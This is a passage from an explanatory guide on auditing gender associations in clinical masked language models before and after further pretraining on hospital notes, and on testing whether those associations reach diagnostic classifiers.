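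The number of significant topics is a poor measure of how much further pretraining changes the predictions, because it depends on the number of templates. SciBERT's gap of 0.129 for heart disease was significant with 18,000 templates, but its gap of 0.832 for analgesics was not significant with 480. The size of the gaps is more informative. Excluding analgesics, the average gap between male and female scores grew from 0.13 to 0.86 with further pretraining, which is a large change in this model.

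### How to read the scores

If the scores use natural logarithms, naming hypertension multiplied SciBERT's probability of male words by about 1.51 and of female words by 1.55. After training on the notes, the factor for male words was nearly unchanged at 1.55, but the factor for female words had fallen to 0.67, so naming hypertension now made female words less likely. The female score moved further than the male score in seven of the eight topics. The exception was mental illness, where most of the shift came from a rise in the male score.

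A negative score means that female words are less likely with the condition visible than with it hidden, though they may still be likely overall. If "woman" has a prior of 0.60, a score of −0.402 lowers it to 0.40, which may well be more than the probability of "man". Zhang and colleagues write that the model went from slightly favouring female words to predicting male ones "almost exclusively". Male words did score higher than female words in almost every topic, but the scores alone cannot show how often the model would predict "he" over "she", so an auditor should also report the raw probabilities.

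"Do not resuscitate" orders are the only topic for which both scores became clearly negative. Naming the order cut the probability of male words to about half its prior and that of female words to about a quarter. The lost probability must have gone to words that are neither male nor female. In the template "[blank] pt is dnr", for example, a model trained on hospital notes might give "this" or "the" a high probability. The gap of 0.72 between the scores still favours male words, but it is based on only 256 templates.

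Analgesics are the only topic in which female words still had the higher score after training. The difference was small, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.48 in a poster by Zhang and colleagues). The shift towards male words was 0.650, about the same as for addiction, but SciBERT had started from a much larger female lead. Its scores for this topic were also unusually high for both genders. A template such as "[blank] is prescribed codeine" may explain this, because the blank could hold the name of a drug when "codeine" is hidden, and showing "codeine" makes a word for a person more likely there.

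The notes don't obviously explain all of these shifts. Hypertension came up about equally often per man and per woman in the discharge notes, so a model that matched the notes exactly would score close to zero for both.

### What else could have changed

SciBERT was trained on scientific papers, which rarely contain "yo", "hx" or "htn". It may already have associated hypertension with gender, but the templates may not have revealed this because they used abbreviations it had rarely seen. Training on notes would then have both taught the model the abbreviations and changed its associations. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the differences became significant. It doesn't easily explain why the shift went towards men in every topic, but it could have made the shift look larger than it was.

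An auditor can separate the two effects by scoring each sentence twice, once in shorthand and once written out ("this is an 82-year-old [blank] with a history of hypertension"). If the shift appears only in shorthand, the starting model's unfamiliarity with the abbreviations is a likely cause. If it appears in both versions, the associations have probably changed.

### Other measures can disagree

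In *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023) hid the diagnosis in sentences such as "A woman is diagnosed with [blank]" and compared the diagnoses that models predicted for men and women. The overlap between the two lists was 0.71 for BERT, 0.909 for BioBERT and 0.857 for ClinicalBERT, where 1 would mean the lists were identical.

ClinicalBERT is BioBERT after further pretraining on MIMIC-III notes, so the last two figures give a before-and-after comparison like that of Zhang and colleagues. Here the notes made little difference. ClinicalBERT's top answers for both genders were pneumonia and HIV, with anxiety third for women and diabetes third for men. However, the overlap depends only on which diagnoses are listed, so every one of them could become much more likely for men without changing it.

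Kim and colleagues also tested the biomedical models on coronary artery disease with two methods, which gave opposite results. When they hid the gender word, female words were more likely than male ones. When they kept the gender word, hid the other words one at a time and added up their log probabilities, sentences about men scored higher. The methods also disagreed on cardiac catheterisation, a procedure for examining and treating the heart, but there the first favoured men and the second favoured women. One possible reason is that the first method does not correct for the prior, which is how likely each gender word is in such sentences whatever the disease. If female words have a higher prior, they can score higher even when the disease itself raises the probability of male words.

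Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, compared models' numerical representations of words instead of their predictions. They found significant associations between gender and medical conditions in BioBERT compared with general BERT models, which suggests that further pretraining on scientific papers can also strengthen these associations. They did not test a model trained on clinical notes.

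Their lists of conditions are useful for any audit. One contains conditions that occur almost only in one sex, such as prostate and ovarian cancer. If a pronoun test shows no link between ovarian cancer and female words, the test is not working. Another list contains conditions with a sex ratio of at most 1.25 to 1, such as meningitis and cellulitis (a skin infection). A strong link between cellulitis and male words indicates either a bias or a fault in the correction for the prior.

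### Scores change between checkpoints and seeds

Zhang and colleagues report one training run and score the model at its end. The scores would have been different if they had stopped earlier or fed in the notes in another order, and research on pretraining suggests the difference could be substantial. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. The order of the notes depends on the seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, including the model's initial values and which words to hide.

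Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, tested saved checkpoints of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model. For each of 923 professions, they used a sentence such as "[blank] is a nurse" and divided the model's probability of "he" in the blank by its probability of "she". They looked only at the second half of training, when the training loss had long been falling very little and one would expect the model to be stable.

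The ratios kept changing across checkpoints. Tang and Jiang measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of each profession's ratio by its average. In RoBERTa, the result ranged from 0.21 for the most stable profession to 0.95 for the least stable. The model's certainty about the pronoun and the profession's frequency in the training text made little difference to the variation.

The final gap for hypertension in the table illustrates what this could mean for a clinical audit. The scores differ by 0.842, so naming the condition multiplied the odds of a male word over a female word by about 2.3. With a relative variation of 0.21, this factor would typically move by about 0.5 in either direction from one checkpoint to the next, and would still favour men. With a variation of 0.95, it would move by about 2.2, and at some checkpoints it would no longer favour men.

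The scores also depended on the seed. Tang and Jiang compared five BERT models that differed only in their seed, and the correlation between two models' scores for the same professions was about 0.60. A profession could lean strongly male in one model and much less so in another. The correction for the prior added to this variation, because Tang and Jiang estimated the prior from a single template and the estimate varied a great deal between seeds.

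They concluded that it is risky to train a model further on some text and treat the resulting change in its gender scores as a property of that text. This applies directly to clinical notes, but their evidence comes from professions and from models trained from scratch. They acknowledge that continued training on a smaller, specialised collection could behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over hundreds or thousands of templates per topic, which evens out fluctuations in single sentences.

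Averaging does not remove a fluctuation that affects all templates at once. If a checkpoint happens to give "she" a low probability whenever a medical term is present, the female scores will fall in every topic. The eight shifts in the table all come from one model, so they are not independent. They are strong evidence that this model moved towards male words, but much weaker evidence about how far another run on the same notes would move.

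Some of the variation may come from the tests rather than the models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small generative models of five sizes with ten seeds each. The models' general abilities were largely stable across seeds, but their gender bias scores varied widely. The researchers suspect that small benchmarks and badly written test items caused this. They also found that a strong preference for male words appeared suddenly, within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, as the models began to learn which pronoun goes with which noun.

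More and better test sentences would reduce measurement noise, but only more training runs can show how much the models themselves differ. An audit needs both because a single score can't separate measurement noise from variation between training runs.

### Setting up a new audit

**The same model should be tested before and after further pretraining**, with identical sentences, gender words and scoring code. Testing only the finished model doesn't show what the notes contributed. For example, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) found that ClinicalBERT was less likely to predict "refused" for White women than for White men. The audit did not include BioBERT, the model from which ClinicalBERT was trained, so the difference could have existed before any training on notes. Comparing two unrelated models doesn't solve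 this problem, because they differ in many ways besides their exposure to notes.

**Real sentences are a useful addition to invented ones.** Invented templates are easy to control and vary, but they may not resemble the text the model will process in use. Soetan took 98 sentences of 5 to 30 words from MIMIC-III that describe a patient's behaviour, and inserted descriptions of the patient. These sentences are closer to practice, although Soetan concedes that the inserted descriptions may be rare in actual notes. ClinicalBERT had also trained on the notes that the sentences came from. A hospital can avoid this by taking its test sentences from notes set aside before training. It would also need to remove every other clue to gender, such as "husband" or "hysterectomy", because the model would otherwise use those clues.

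**The gender words should fit the sentence.** "Male" fits before "pt is dnr" but "he" does not, and a word that breaks the grammar gets a tiny probability for reasons unrelated to the condition. Kurita and colleagues restricted their test to common words that fit the templates because other words made the scores unstable. The male and female words should also come in pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman". The team should record the total probability of all the gender words, because if it is very small, the score compares two very unlikely answers.

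**Estimate the prior from many sentences.** Tang and Jiang's results show that relying on one sentence is risky. The team can calculate a separate prior for each sentence pattern, as the formula requires, then leave out one pattern at a time and check whether the result holds. For a second estimate, the team can replace the hidden condition with a range of ordinary conditions and average the probabilities, which avoids the unnatural sentence with two blanks.

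**The team should repeat the training with several seeds.** With a fixed starting model, the seeds change the order of the notes and the choice of hidden words. Five runs take five times as much computing as one, but this is manageable for a model the size of BERT, given that Zhang and colleagues needed only four graphics cards. The team should also save several checkpoints towards the end of each run and score all of them. If the team can do only one run, it should at least score the last few checkpoints, though this cannot show how much another seed would have changed the result.

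Varying the starting model as well would show whether the shift depends on the particular copy of BERT the team used. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their seeds, so the team doesn't need to train its own from scratch. They recommend a paired comparison for this kind of question. The team measures the gap between male and female scores for each version before and after training it on the notes, then averages the change in the gap over all versions.

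Sellam and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of that average with a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap. A program draws a random sample of the versions and a random sample of the test sentences, allowing repeats in both. It calculates the average change for this combination and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results give a range for the true change. The range is wide if the versions disagree, even when there are thousands of sentences. The test used by Zhang and colleagues cannot show this disagreement. When templates are near copies of one another, the program should draw whole sentence patterns instead of single sentences.

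The test needs to be adapted for generative models. In "this is a 60 yo man with a hx of htn", a generative model assigns a probability to "man" before reaching the condition. The team can either move the condition to the front ("Hx of htn. [He or she] was admitted with chest pain") or calculate the probability of the whole sentence with each gender word in turn. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) used whole sentences in this way to compare generative models with masked language models trained on the same text, and counted how often each kind chose a male, female or neutral pronoun. Both kinds strongly favored male pronouns, the generative models slightly more so, and the masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the generative models did. Larger models of both kinds used more female pronouns.

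These differences arose even though the training text was the same. A hospital that replaces a small masked model with a large generative one could therefore see its gender scores change for reasons unrelated to its notes, so it would need to measure a new baseline on the generative model before training it further. The team should also count "they" and "the patient" as possible answers, because a shift from "she" to "they" differs from a shift from "she" to "he".

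## Work out where a gender association came from

A before-and-after test can show that further pretraining changed a model's pronoun predictions, but not why. A link between men and a condition can come from a real difference in prevalence, from men being the majority of patients in the notes, from documentation bias, or from the training, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse associations in the notes. The remedy depends on the source. A hospital may want to keep an association that reflects a real difference in prevalence, and editing the notes may do little about one that the training created.

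### Splitting the odds into four factors

The four origins multiply if the team works with odds, meaning the probability of a male word divided by the probability of a female word:

model's odds = prevalence ratio × patient ratio × recording ratio × training factor

The prevalence ratio compares how common the condition is in men and in women. The patient ratio is the number of men per woman in the notes. The recording ratio compares the share of true cases that staff record in men with the share they record in women. The training factor is whatever remains of the association after accounting for these three ratios.

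In the invented ward described earlier, the prevalence ratio is 1, the patient ratio is 560 ÷ 440, or 1.27, and the recording ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.20. Their product is 1.53, which corresponds to a male share of 60 percent. If a model trained on these notes makes male words three times as likely as female words next to the condition, the training factor is 3 ÷ 1.53, or about 2.

An inherited association has the same direction and about the same strength in the model as in its training text, so its training factor is close to 1. An amplified association has the same direction but is stronger in the model, as in this example. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) uses a measure that is zero when a model's predictions are exactly as biased as its training labels, positive when they are more biased and negative when they are less. A model that exactly copies a hospital's underdiagnosis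 of women would score zero, so a score of zero does not mean the model is fair.

Each factor needs its own evidence. The patient ratio comes from a count of patients. The prevalence ratio has to come from an outside source, such as a health survey, because the hospital's own diagnoses already reflect any underdiagnosis. The recording ratio needs data that do not depend on who wrote the note, such as laboratory results. If men with the condition are more likely than women with it to reach the ward, that adds another factor, which nobody can detect from the notes alone. The training factor is the easiest to estimate because the team has both the notes and the model.

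### Three conditions compared with the notes

The log probability bias score divides by the prior, so it should already remove the patient ratio. A model that matched its notes exactly would then show a predictable gap between its male and female scores:

expected gap = log (male odds among patients with the condition ÷ male odds among all patients)

Zhang and colleagues published the figures needed for this comparison but did not make it, so the expected gaps below are new calculations. Men account for 56.07 percent of the 30,598 records in their main set of diagnosis tasks, which gives odds of 1.276. For HIV, 64.6 percent of matching patients were men, or odds of 1.825. The expected gap for HIV is therefore log(1.825 ÷ 1.276), or 0.36. Positive gaps in the table favour male words.

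| Condition | Men among matching patients | Expected gap | Gap in SciBERT | Gap after training on notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| HIV | 64.6% | 0.36 | −0.19 | 1.86 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.31 | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The model seems to have amplified the association between HIV and men. In the notes, a mention of HIV raises the odds that the patient is male by a factor of 1.4, while in the model it raises the odds of a male word by a factor of 6.4. For hypertension, the model has a clear gender association even though the notes contain almost none. For mental illness, the model's association runs in the opposite direction from the notes, where words for mental illness came up less often per man than per woman. SciBERT, which had never been trained on the notes, was already close to the expected value, and training on the notes moved the model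 away from it.

Zhang and colleagues explain the shift as a move towards the gender majority in the training data. They note that hypertension is about equally common in men and women in the general population but appears more often in men's discharge notes. That is true of the raw count, but the score is supposed to remove the effect of the male majority. Even if the correction for the prior failed completely, the male majority would add only 0.24 to each expected gap. Hypertension would still be 0.61 too high, and mental illness would still have the wrong sign.

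After training, the model was further from the notes than SciBERT had been in every topic except analgesics. In those seven topics, the gap exceeded the expected value by 0.48 to 1.51. The expected and observed gaps correlate at 0.59 across all eight topics, but at only 0.06 without HIV. The model seems to have learned a general lean towards male words beside medical terms, and the gender proportions of each condition explain little of the rest.

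### Hypertension in the billing codes

Billing codes are a second way to count. Zhang and colleagues list the share of men and women with each diagnosis code in an appendix, but the two columns appear to be swapped. As printed, 42.38 percent of men and 40.04 percent of women had a code for essential hypertension, the ordinary form without complications. Since 56.07 percent of the patients are men, those figures imply an overall prevalence of 41.35 percent. Swapping them gives 41.07 percent, which matches the overall prevalence in the same table.

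Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, is a clearer test because the male and female shares are further apart. The columns as printed imply an overall prevalence of 31.2 percent. Swapping them gives 32.7 percent, which matches the table. Anyone using the appendix should therefore swap the male and female column labels.

On that reading, hypertension was coded in 42.38 percent of women and 40.04 percent of men, so the expected gap is log(40.04 ÷ 42.38), or −0.06, slightly in favour of female words. Neither the words in the notes nor the codes can explain the model's gap of 0.84.

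The codes are not independent of the notes. The hospital's billing department assigned them after the stay, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may contain errors or biases. If doctors overlooked hypertension in women, it could be missing from both the codes and the notes. But such omissions could not explain the model's lean, because a model can learn only from what staff wrote, and they mentioned hypertension about as often per woman as per man. Biased wording around the diagnosis could still contribute to the lean.

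### Patients, priors and templates

The comparison has three weaknesses. The first is that it counts patients, while the model learns from words. Each patient has equal weight in the count, but a man with forty notes from a long stay affects training far more than a woman with two. Staff might also write "72 yo M with htn" about men and "pt with htn" about women, which would give the model more male examples. The team can check by counting the sentences in which a gender word appears near the condition. If male words made up 56 percent of gender words overall, they would have to make up about 75 percent of those near hypertension for the notes alone to produce a gap of 0.84. A difference that large is possible, but it would be easy to find.

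The published algorithm leaves unclear how Zhang and colleagues calculated the prior, which is the probability of a gendered word when the condition is hidden from the sentence. If the method they used to hide the condition made the prior for male words unusually low, male scores would rise for every condition. A faulty prior could therefore produce the same general lean toward male words as a real preference for them.

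The measure of amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) assumes that the test data have the same distribution as the training data. Templates may not meet this assumption because they are artificial, and real notes may contain few sentences like "[blank] has a pmh of hiv".

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the gender of people in images generated by Stable Diffusion with the gender of people in its training images, for 62 occupations. At first the model seemed to amplify the training imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. For engineers, 25 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the generated images showed women.

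The prompts did not mention gender, but many training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the occupation. Captions gave the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics but only 30 percent of the male ones. Among the engineer images whose captions did not mention gender, 10 percent showed women, the same share as in the generated images. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that had no gender words and closely resembled the prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.35 points.

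The same mistake is easy to make with templates, though clinical notes are very different from images. A better comparison uses real sentences about hypertension, taken from the notes set aside for testing, that contain no other clues to gender. The team hides the gender word in each sentence and averages the model's probability for male words, counting only male and female words. If 56 percent of the hidden words were male and the model's average is also 56 percent, the model has matched the notes, and the large gap in the templates comes from the templates themselves. If the average is 75 percent, the model has amplified the association in the notes.

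### How 56 percent becomes 100 percent

A model can match the gender balance of its training notes and still amplify the imbalance when it generates text. Suppose it gives "man" a probability of 0.56 and "woman" 0.44 in a sentence with no other clue to gender. Software that always chooses the more likely word will write "man" every time, while software that picks words at random according to their probabilities will write "man" about 56% of the time.

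Many generative models have a setting called temperature, which can be set between these extremes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which raises a probability of 56 percent to 62 percent. Auditors who count only top answers would mistake an effect of this setting for an effect of the notes or the training.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured gender bias separately in the top answers and the probabilities of a model that labels activities in photographs. The top answers amplified the training set's gender imbalance by 9.7 percentage points on average. The probabilities amplified it by 3.2 points, so choosing the top answer was not the only cause. After they adjusted the probabilities to match the training set, the top answers still amplified the imbalance by 6.7 points.

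They suspect that part of the amplification in the probabilities came from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, but they did not test this. As their model overfitted, its probabilities moved closer to 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues made only two passes over their notes, which makes severe overfitting less likely, although copied passages meant that the model was trained on some sentences many more times.

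### Soetan's case against the notes

Soetan draws the strongest conclusion about origins, that the bias in ClinicalBERT is "predominantly model-generated rather than data-inherited". If that were right, hospitals would gain little from balancing their notes.

The audit used 98 sentences to compare the model's probabilities for words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" across eight combinations of race and gender, with White men as the reference group. Soetan then compared the direction of each difference with how often the word appeared in notes about each racial group. Of 32 significant findings, 21 went in the opposite direction to the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

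The total of 32 is probably a counting error. The paper lists only 17 significant findings, and its two tables comparing the model with the notes have 20 rows, 14 of them contradictions. One table has 12 rows with 7 contradictions, and the other has 8 rows with 7 contradictions. Counting the 12-row table twice gives 32 rows and 21 contradictions, as well as the published totals for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. The 12-row table also includes words such as "cooperative" that are not among the significant findings.

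A recount of the 17 listed findings does not weaken the pattern. The finding for White women has no matching frequency because the frequencies are by race alone, but 13 of the other 16 contradict the notes. The quality of the frequencies is a problem, though. Soetan reports them per 10,000 tokens, but every figure in the main table matches a percentage of 890 notes for White patients, 130 for Black, 24 for Hispanic and 21 for Asian patients. This suggests a sample of about 1,065 notes from a database of some 2 million. If so, "agitated" appeared in 6 of 130 notes about Black patients and 39 of 890 about White patients. Had the word appeared in one fewer note about a Black patient, two of the contradictions would have been agreements.

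The frequencies are also inconsistent. In the main table, "compliance" is more frequent for Black patients than for White patients (7.69 against 5.17), but in the appendix it is less frequent (6.43 against 8.21). Soetan also acknowledges that overall word frequencies ignore context. A word can be common in a group's notes for reasons unrelated to the test sentences.

The significance tests are also weaker than they look. Soetan reports that all 17 findings survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing, but two of them have a *p*-value of 0.050. With 17 significant results, a value that high passes only if there were no other tests, and Soetan mentions at least two nonsignificant ones in the appendix.

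Even if the frequencies were perfect, the design could not show that the model created the bias, because the audit left out BioBERT. An association that contradicts the hospital notes may come from BioBERT's training texts.

Soetan also calls any difference in direction "amplification", although an association that points the other way is a reversal. Under this rule, the HIV result above would count as faithful to the notes because both gaps favour men, even though the model's gap is five times as large. Mental illness would count as amplified. An auditor should report direction and size separately. Soetan's results give some reason to doubt that ClinicalBERT simply copies word frequencies, but they provide little evidence about gender and do not identify the cause.

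### Comparing models with real prevalence

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared models with both their training text and disease rates in the population. It counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for different groups in The Pile, a large public collection of English text. Men were the most frequently mentioned gender for 59 of the diseases. It then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of generative models trained only on The Pile, with sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America".

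To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' rankings had a tau near zero with real prevalence, for gender as well as for race and ethnicity, but usually agreed better with the counts in the text, especially for gender. So the models reflected who appears in writing about a disease more than who has it. Their agreement with the text was still weak, and weaker in larger models.

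The evidence on real prevalence is limited. Comparable official figures existed for only 15 of the 89 diseases, and only for men and women. With two groups, a ranking is either right or wrong, so a tau near zero means that a model picked the right gender for about half of the 15 diseases. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues also did not divide by a prior, so a model's general preference for one gender would affect its results for every disease.

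Further pretraining on medical text noticeably changed the rankings produced by Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, but did not bring them closer to real prevalence. A hospital should not assume that more medical text will correct a model's errors about who gets which disease.

Real prevalence can be hard to define. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) calls an association "accurate" if it agrees with the medical literature and "conflicting" if it does not. In the paper's table, ClinicalBERT's representation of depression is closer to male words, although doctors diagnose depression more often in women. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are closer to female words, although their rates are about equal in men and women. But the paper's discussion describes depression as closer to female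 words, so that result needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

Sogancioglu and colleagues also point out that diagnosis rates may be biased. Men with depression may seek help less often, or be diagnosed with substance abuse instead. A model that links depression with women would then match the statistics and still help doctors overlook it in men. Before an auditor labels an association accurate, a clinician should check how the reference figures were collected. Surveys that screen everyone are safer than counts of diagnosed patients.

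### When other text weakens an association

Further pretraining does not always shift a model's gender associations towards men or strengthen them. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa, a general model, and MentalRoBERTa, a version trained on mental-health discussions from Reddit. They hid the subject of sentences such as "[blank] has depression" and added up the probabilities each model gave to male, female and neutral words, including first names.

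RoBERTa gave female words a probability of 32 percent and male words 19 percent across 11 mental health conditions, a gap of 13 points. For 11 physical conditions the gap was only 4 points, so most of the 13-point gap was specific to mental health. In MentalRoBERTa the mental health gap fell to 5 points.

Part of that fall may come from a shift to neutral words. RoBERTa gave these words 7 percent and MentalRoBERTa gave them 24 percent, including "OP", Reddit's abbreviation for the original poster. Lin and colleagues report 21 percent for MentalRoBERTa's gendered words. If this is the total for both genders, a 5-point gap means 13 percent for female words and 8 percent for male words. The female share of gendered words would then be 62 percent, close to RoBERTa's 63 percent. An auditor should report this share alongside the gap, because a model may use fewer gendered words and still associate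 a condition with the same gender.

The same study also tested ClinicalLongformer, a model trained on medical notes. It favoured male words for both mental health conditions (14 percent against 10) and physical ones (14 percent against 9). Male words therefore made up about 58 percent of the gendered words for mental health conditions and 61 percent for physical ones. A male majority in the training notes would produce a lean like this, which hardly changes with the condition, and the shares are close to the 56 percent of MIMIC-III patients who are men. The model of Zhang and colleagues had a similar general lean, but it was much larger and appeared in scores that should have removed the effect of a male majority.

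Lin and colleagues did not examine the training texts, so the corpus majority remains a plausible but unproven explanation. The three models also differ in ways other than their training text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) found that demographic patterns in simulated opioid prescribing varied with both the training data and the model's architecture, often unpredictably.

### Retraining on altered notes

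The most direct way to find where an association came from is to change the notes and train again. *Pythia* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind, in which the researchers went back to a checkpoint 7 percent before the end of training and repeated the rest on the same text, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. Any difference between the two finished models must come from the pronouns.

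*Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions. In both model sizes tested, this narrowed the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and those that go against it. The effect was larger in the 1-billion-parameter model, which was initially more biased. These experiments show that pronouns in the training text cause at least part of a model's gender bias, but the experiments concern professions rather than diseases.

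A hospital could do the same with its notes by training one copy of the model on the original notes and another on notes with every gender word swapped, using the same starting model and seed. Associations that come from the notes should change direction, while a preference that comes from the starting model or a faulty prior should stay the same. If these two parts add up, half the difference between the two copies' gender gaps is the part that comes from the notes, and half their sum is the rest.

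Suppose the gap for hypertension is 0.84 with the original notes and −0.40 with the swapped ones. The notes then account for (0.84 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or 0.62, and the remaining 0.22 has another source. The team can compare the 0.62 with the expected gap to see whether training amplified the association in the notes. Training a third copy on equal amounts of text about men and women would show how much of the 0.62 depends on the corpus having more text about one gender.

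The swapped notes will contain impossible patients, such as men who have had a hysterectomy, so nobody should use that copy for care. The calculation is approximate because the two parts may interact. Each version also needs to be trained with several random seeds. That takes a lot of compute for a large generative model, so the team may have to restart from a late checkpoint, as in the *Pythia* experiment, or train on a sample of the notes.

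## Test whether the shift reaches diagnoses and risk predictions

Hospitals use language models to flag likely diagnoses or to estimate the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital, not to guess pronouns. A shift towards male words may never affect a patient, and a classifier can fail women even when the pronoun scores of its underlying model are balanced. A team therefore has to test the classifier itself. It can compare the classifier's errors for men and women on real notes, and change the gender words in a note to see whether the output changes.

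### From a pronoun to a diagnosis

A pronoun test measures how likely "man" is, given the condition. A diagnostic classifier works in the other direction and estimates how likely the condition is, given the note. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(man | condition) ÷ P(man) = P(condition | man) ÷ P(condition).

The left side is the ratio inside the log probability bias score. If a model's probabilities were consistent, the gap between its male and female scores would therefore equal log [P(condition | man) ÷ P(condition | woman)]. After training on the notes, Zhang and colleagues' model had a gap of 0.84 for hypertension. If its probabilities were consistent, the model would rate hypertension 2.3 times as likely in a man as in a woman, given only the patient's gender.

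A classifier usually has much more information than that. Gender adds little when a note lists three blood pressure drugs, but it can add more when the input is a two-line nursing note. Masked language models are also too inconsistent for the rule to hold exactly, and training on a task can change how much weight gender gets. An auditor can use the pronoun score to predict which way errors would be skewed, but not whether they will be.

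### Recall, specificity and parity gaps

Suppose a classifier screens 500 men and 400 women for a condition that 20 percent of each group have.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition, flagged | 80 | 56 |
| Have the condition, missed | 20 | 24 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Do not have it, not flagged | 360 | 304 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Here it is 80 percent for men (80 of 100) and 70 percent for women (56 of 80), a recall gap of 10 percentage points in favour of men. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier does not flag. It is 90 percent for men and 95 percent for women, a gap of 5 points in favour of women. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of all men and all women flagged. The classifier flags 24 percent of the men and 18 percent of the women, so the parity gap is 6 points.

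A classifier that gives women consistently lower scores has lower recall and higher specificity for them. If a lean towards men carried over from the language model to the diagnoses, it should produce this pattern of errors.

The recall gap matters most when the main danger is a missed case, which is why Zhang and colleagues prioritized it. They add that a classifier that never flags anyone has perfect specificity for both groups and so no specificity gap. But it has no recall gap either, because its recall is zero for both groups, so an auditor should report each group's recall alongside the gap. Specificity matters more when a false alarm leads to a risky procedure. The parity gap is hard to interpret in medicine, since even a perfect classifier will have one whenever a condition is more common in one gender.

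Recall and specificity also depend on the labels, unlike the parity gap. If doctors never diagnosed some women who had the condition, those women are labeled non-cases, and a classifier that also misses them loses no recall.

### The 57 prediction tasks

Zhang and colleagues built 57 classifiers on their notes-trained model. One predicted death in hospital from the notes of the first 48 hours. Another 28 used all of a patient's notes to predict diagnoses: 25 groups of conditions, plus "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease". The last 28 predicted the same diagnoses from a single early note.

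They froze the language model so that training on the tasks could not change its weights. They split each note into pieces of up to 512 tokens, ran these through the model, and trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from the model's output. The network also used the patient's age and three standard scores for how ill the patient was at admission. For each task, they chose the cut-off for flagging a patient that gave the best F1 score on a validation set, and used it for both genders.

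Freezing the language model preserves whatever it learned from the notes, whereas a hospital would often train the whole model and might overwrite some of it. The experiment may therefore show more bias than a hospital's model would have. The age and severity scores may instead hide some of the language model's bias, because they give the classifier information that does not pass through the language model.

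The team recalculated each gap on 1,000 random samples of the test set and counted the gap as significant if the middle 95 percent of the results excluded zero.

| Measure | Significant gaps in 57 tasks | Higher for men | Higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Specificity | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Parity (share flagged) | 25 | 9 | 16 |

With 57 tests at this level, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps, so 13 recall gaps are good evidence that some of these classifiers work better for one gender. The evidence that they generally favour men is weak. If each gap were equally likely to favour men or women, eight or more of the 13 would favour men 29 percent of the time, and the gaps are not independent because the tasks overlap. Nine recall gaps remained in a version of the model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to hide gender.

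In the other two rows, where there was a significant difference, the classifiers mostly flagged women more often and mostly had lower specificity for women. This does not fit a simple transfer of the pronoun shift, because a lean towards men should have led the classifiers to flag men more often and give them more of the false alarms. The mismatch may be partly because some diagnoses were more common in women, who had the higher rate in 15 of the 28 tasks that use all notes, once the swapped columns in the appendix are corrected.

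### What survives the correction for multiple tests

Zhang and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which left six of the 13 recall gaps between men and women significant. The corrected table has entries that cannot be right, however:

- It puts the share of the six recall gaps that favour men at 30 percent, which would be 1.8 tasks.
- It puts the share of the 23 remaining parity gaps that favour men at 67 percent, or about 15 tasks, although only nine favoured men before the correction.
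- It lists 35 recall gaps for patients insured through Medicare, up from 33, although a correction at the same significance level can only remove findings.

The percentages in the uncorrected table all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so it is the safer source. Some recall gaps between men and women exist, and perhaps half would remain after correction, but their overall direction is unknown. If the printed figure of 30 percent is roughly correct, most of the remaining gaps favour women.

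### No classifier without the notes

The largest weakness for anyone interested in further pretraining is a missing comparison. Zhang and colleagues scored pronouns in both SciBERT and the notes-trained model, but they built classifiers only on the notes-trained model. A classifier built on SciBERT might have had the same 13 recall gaps, or more. **The gaps therefore cannot be credited to the notes on which the model was pretrained.**

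They could have several other causes. Men made up 56 percent of the patients in the main set of tasks, so the classifiers had more male examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complex combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to identify. The billing codes used as labels may also be less accurate for one gender.

The classifiers did have access to gender. A small network could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.92, using only the frozen model's numbers. This is unsurprising because the notes are full of pronouns, and it does not show that the classifiers used gender to make their predictions.

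### Random seeds in clinical classifiers

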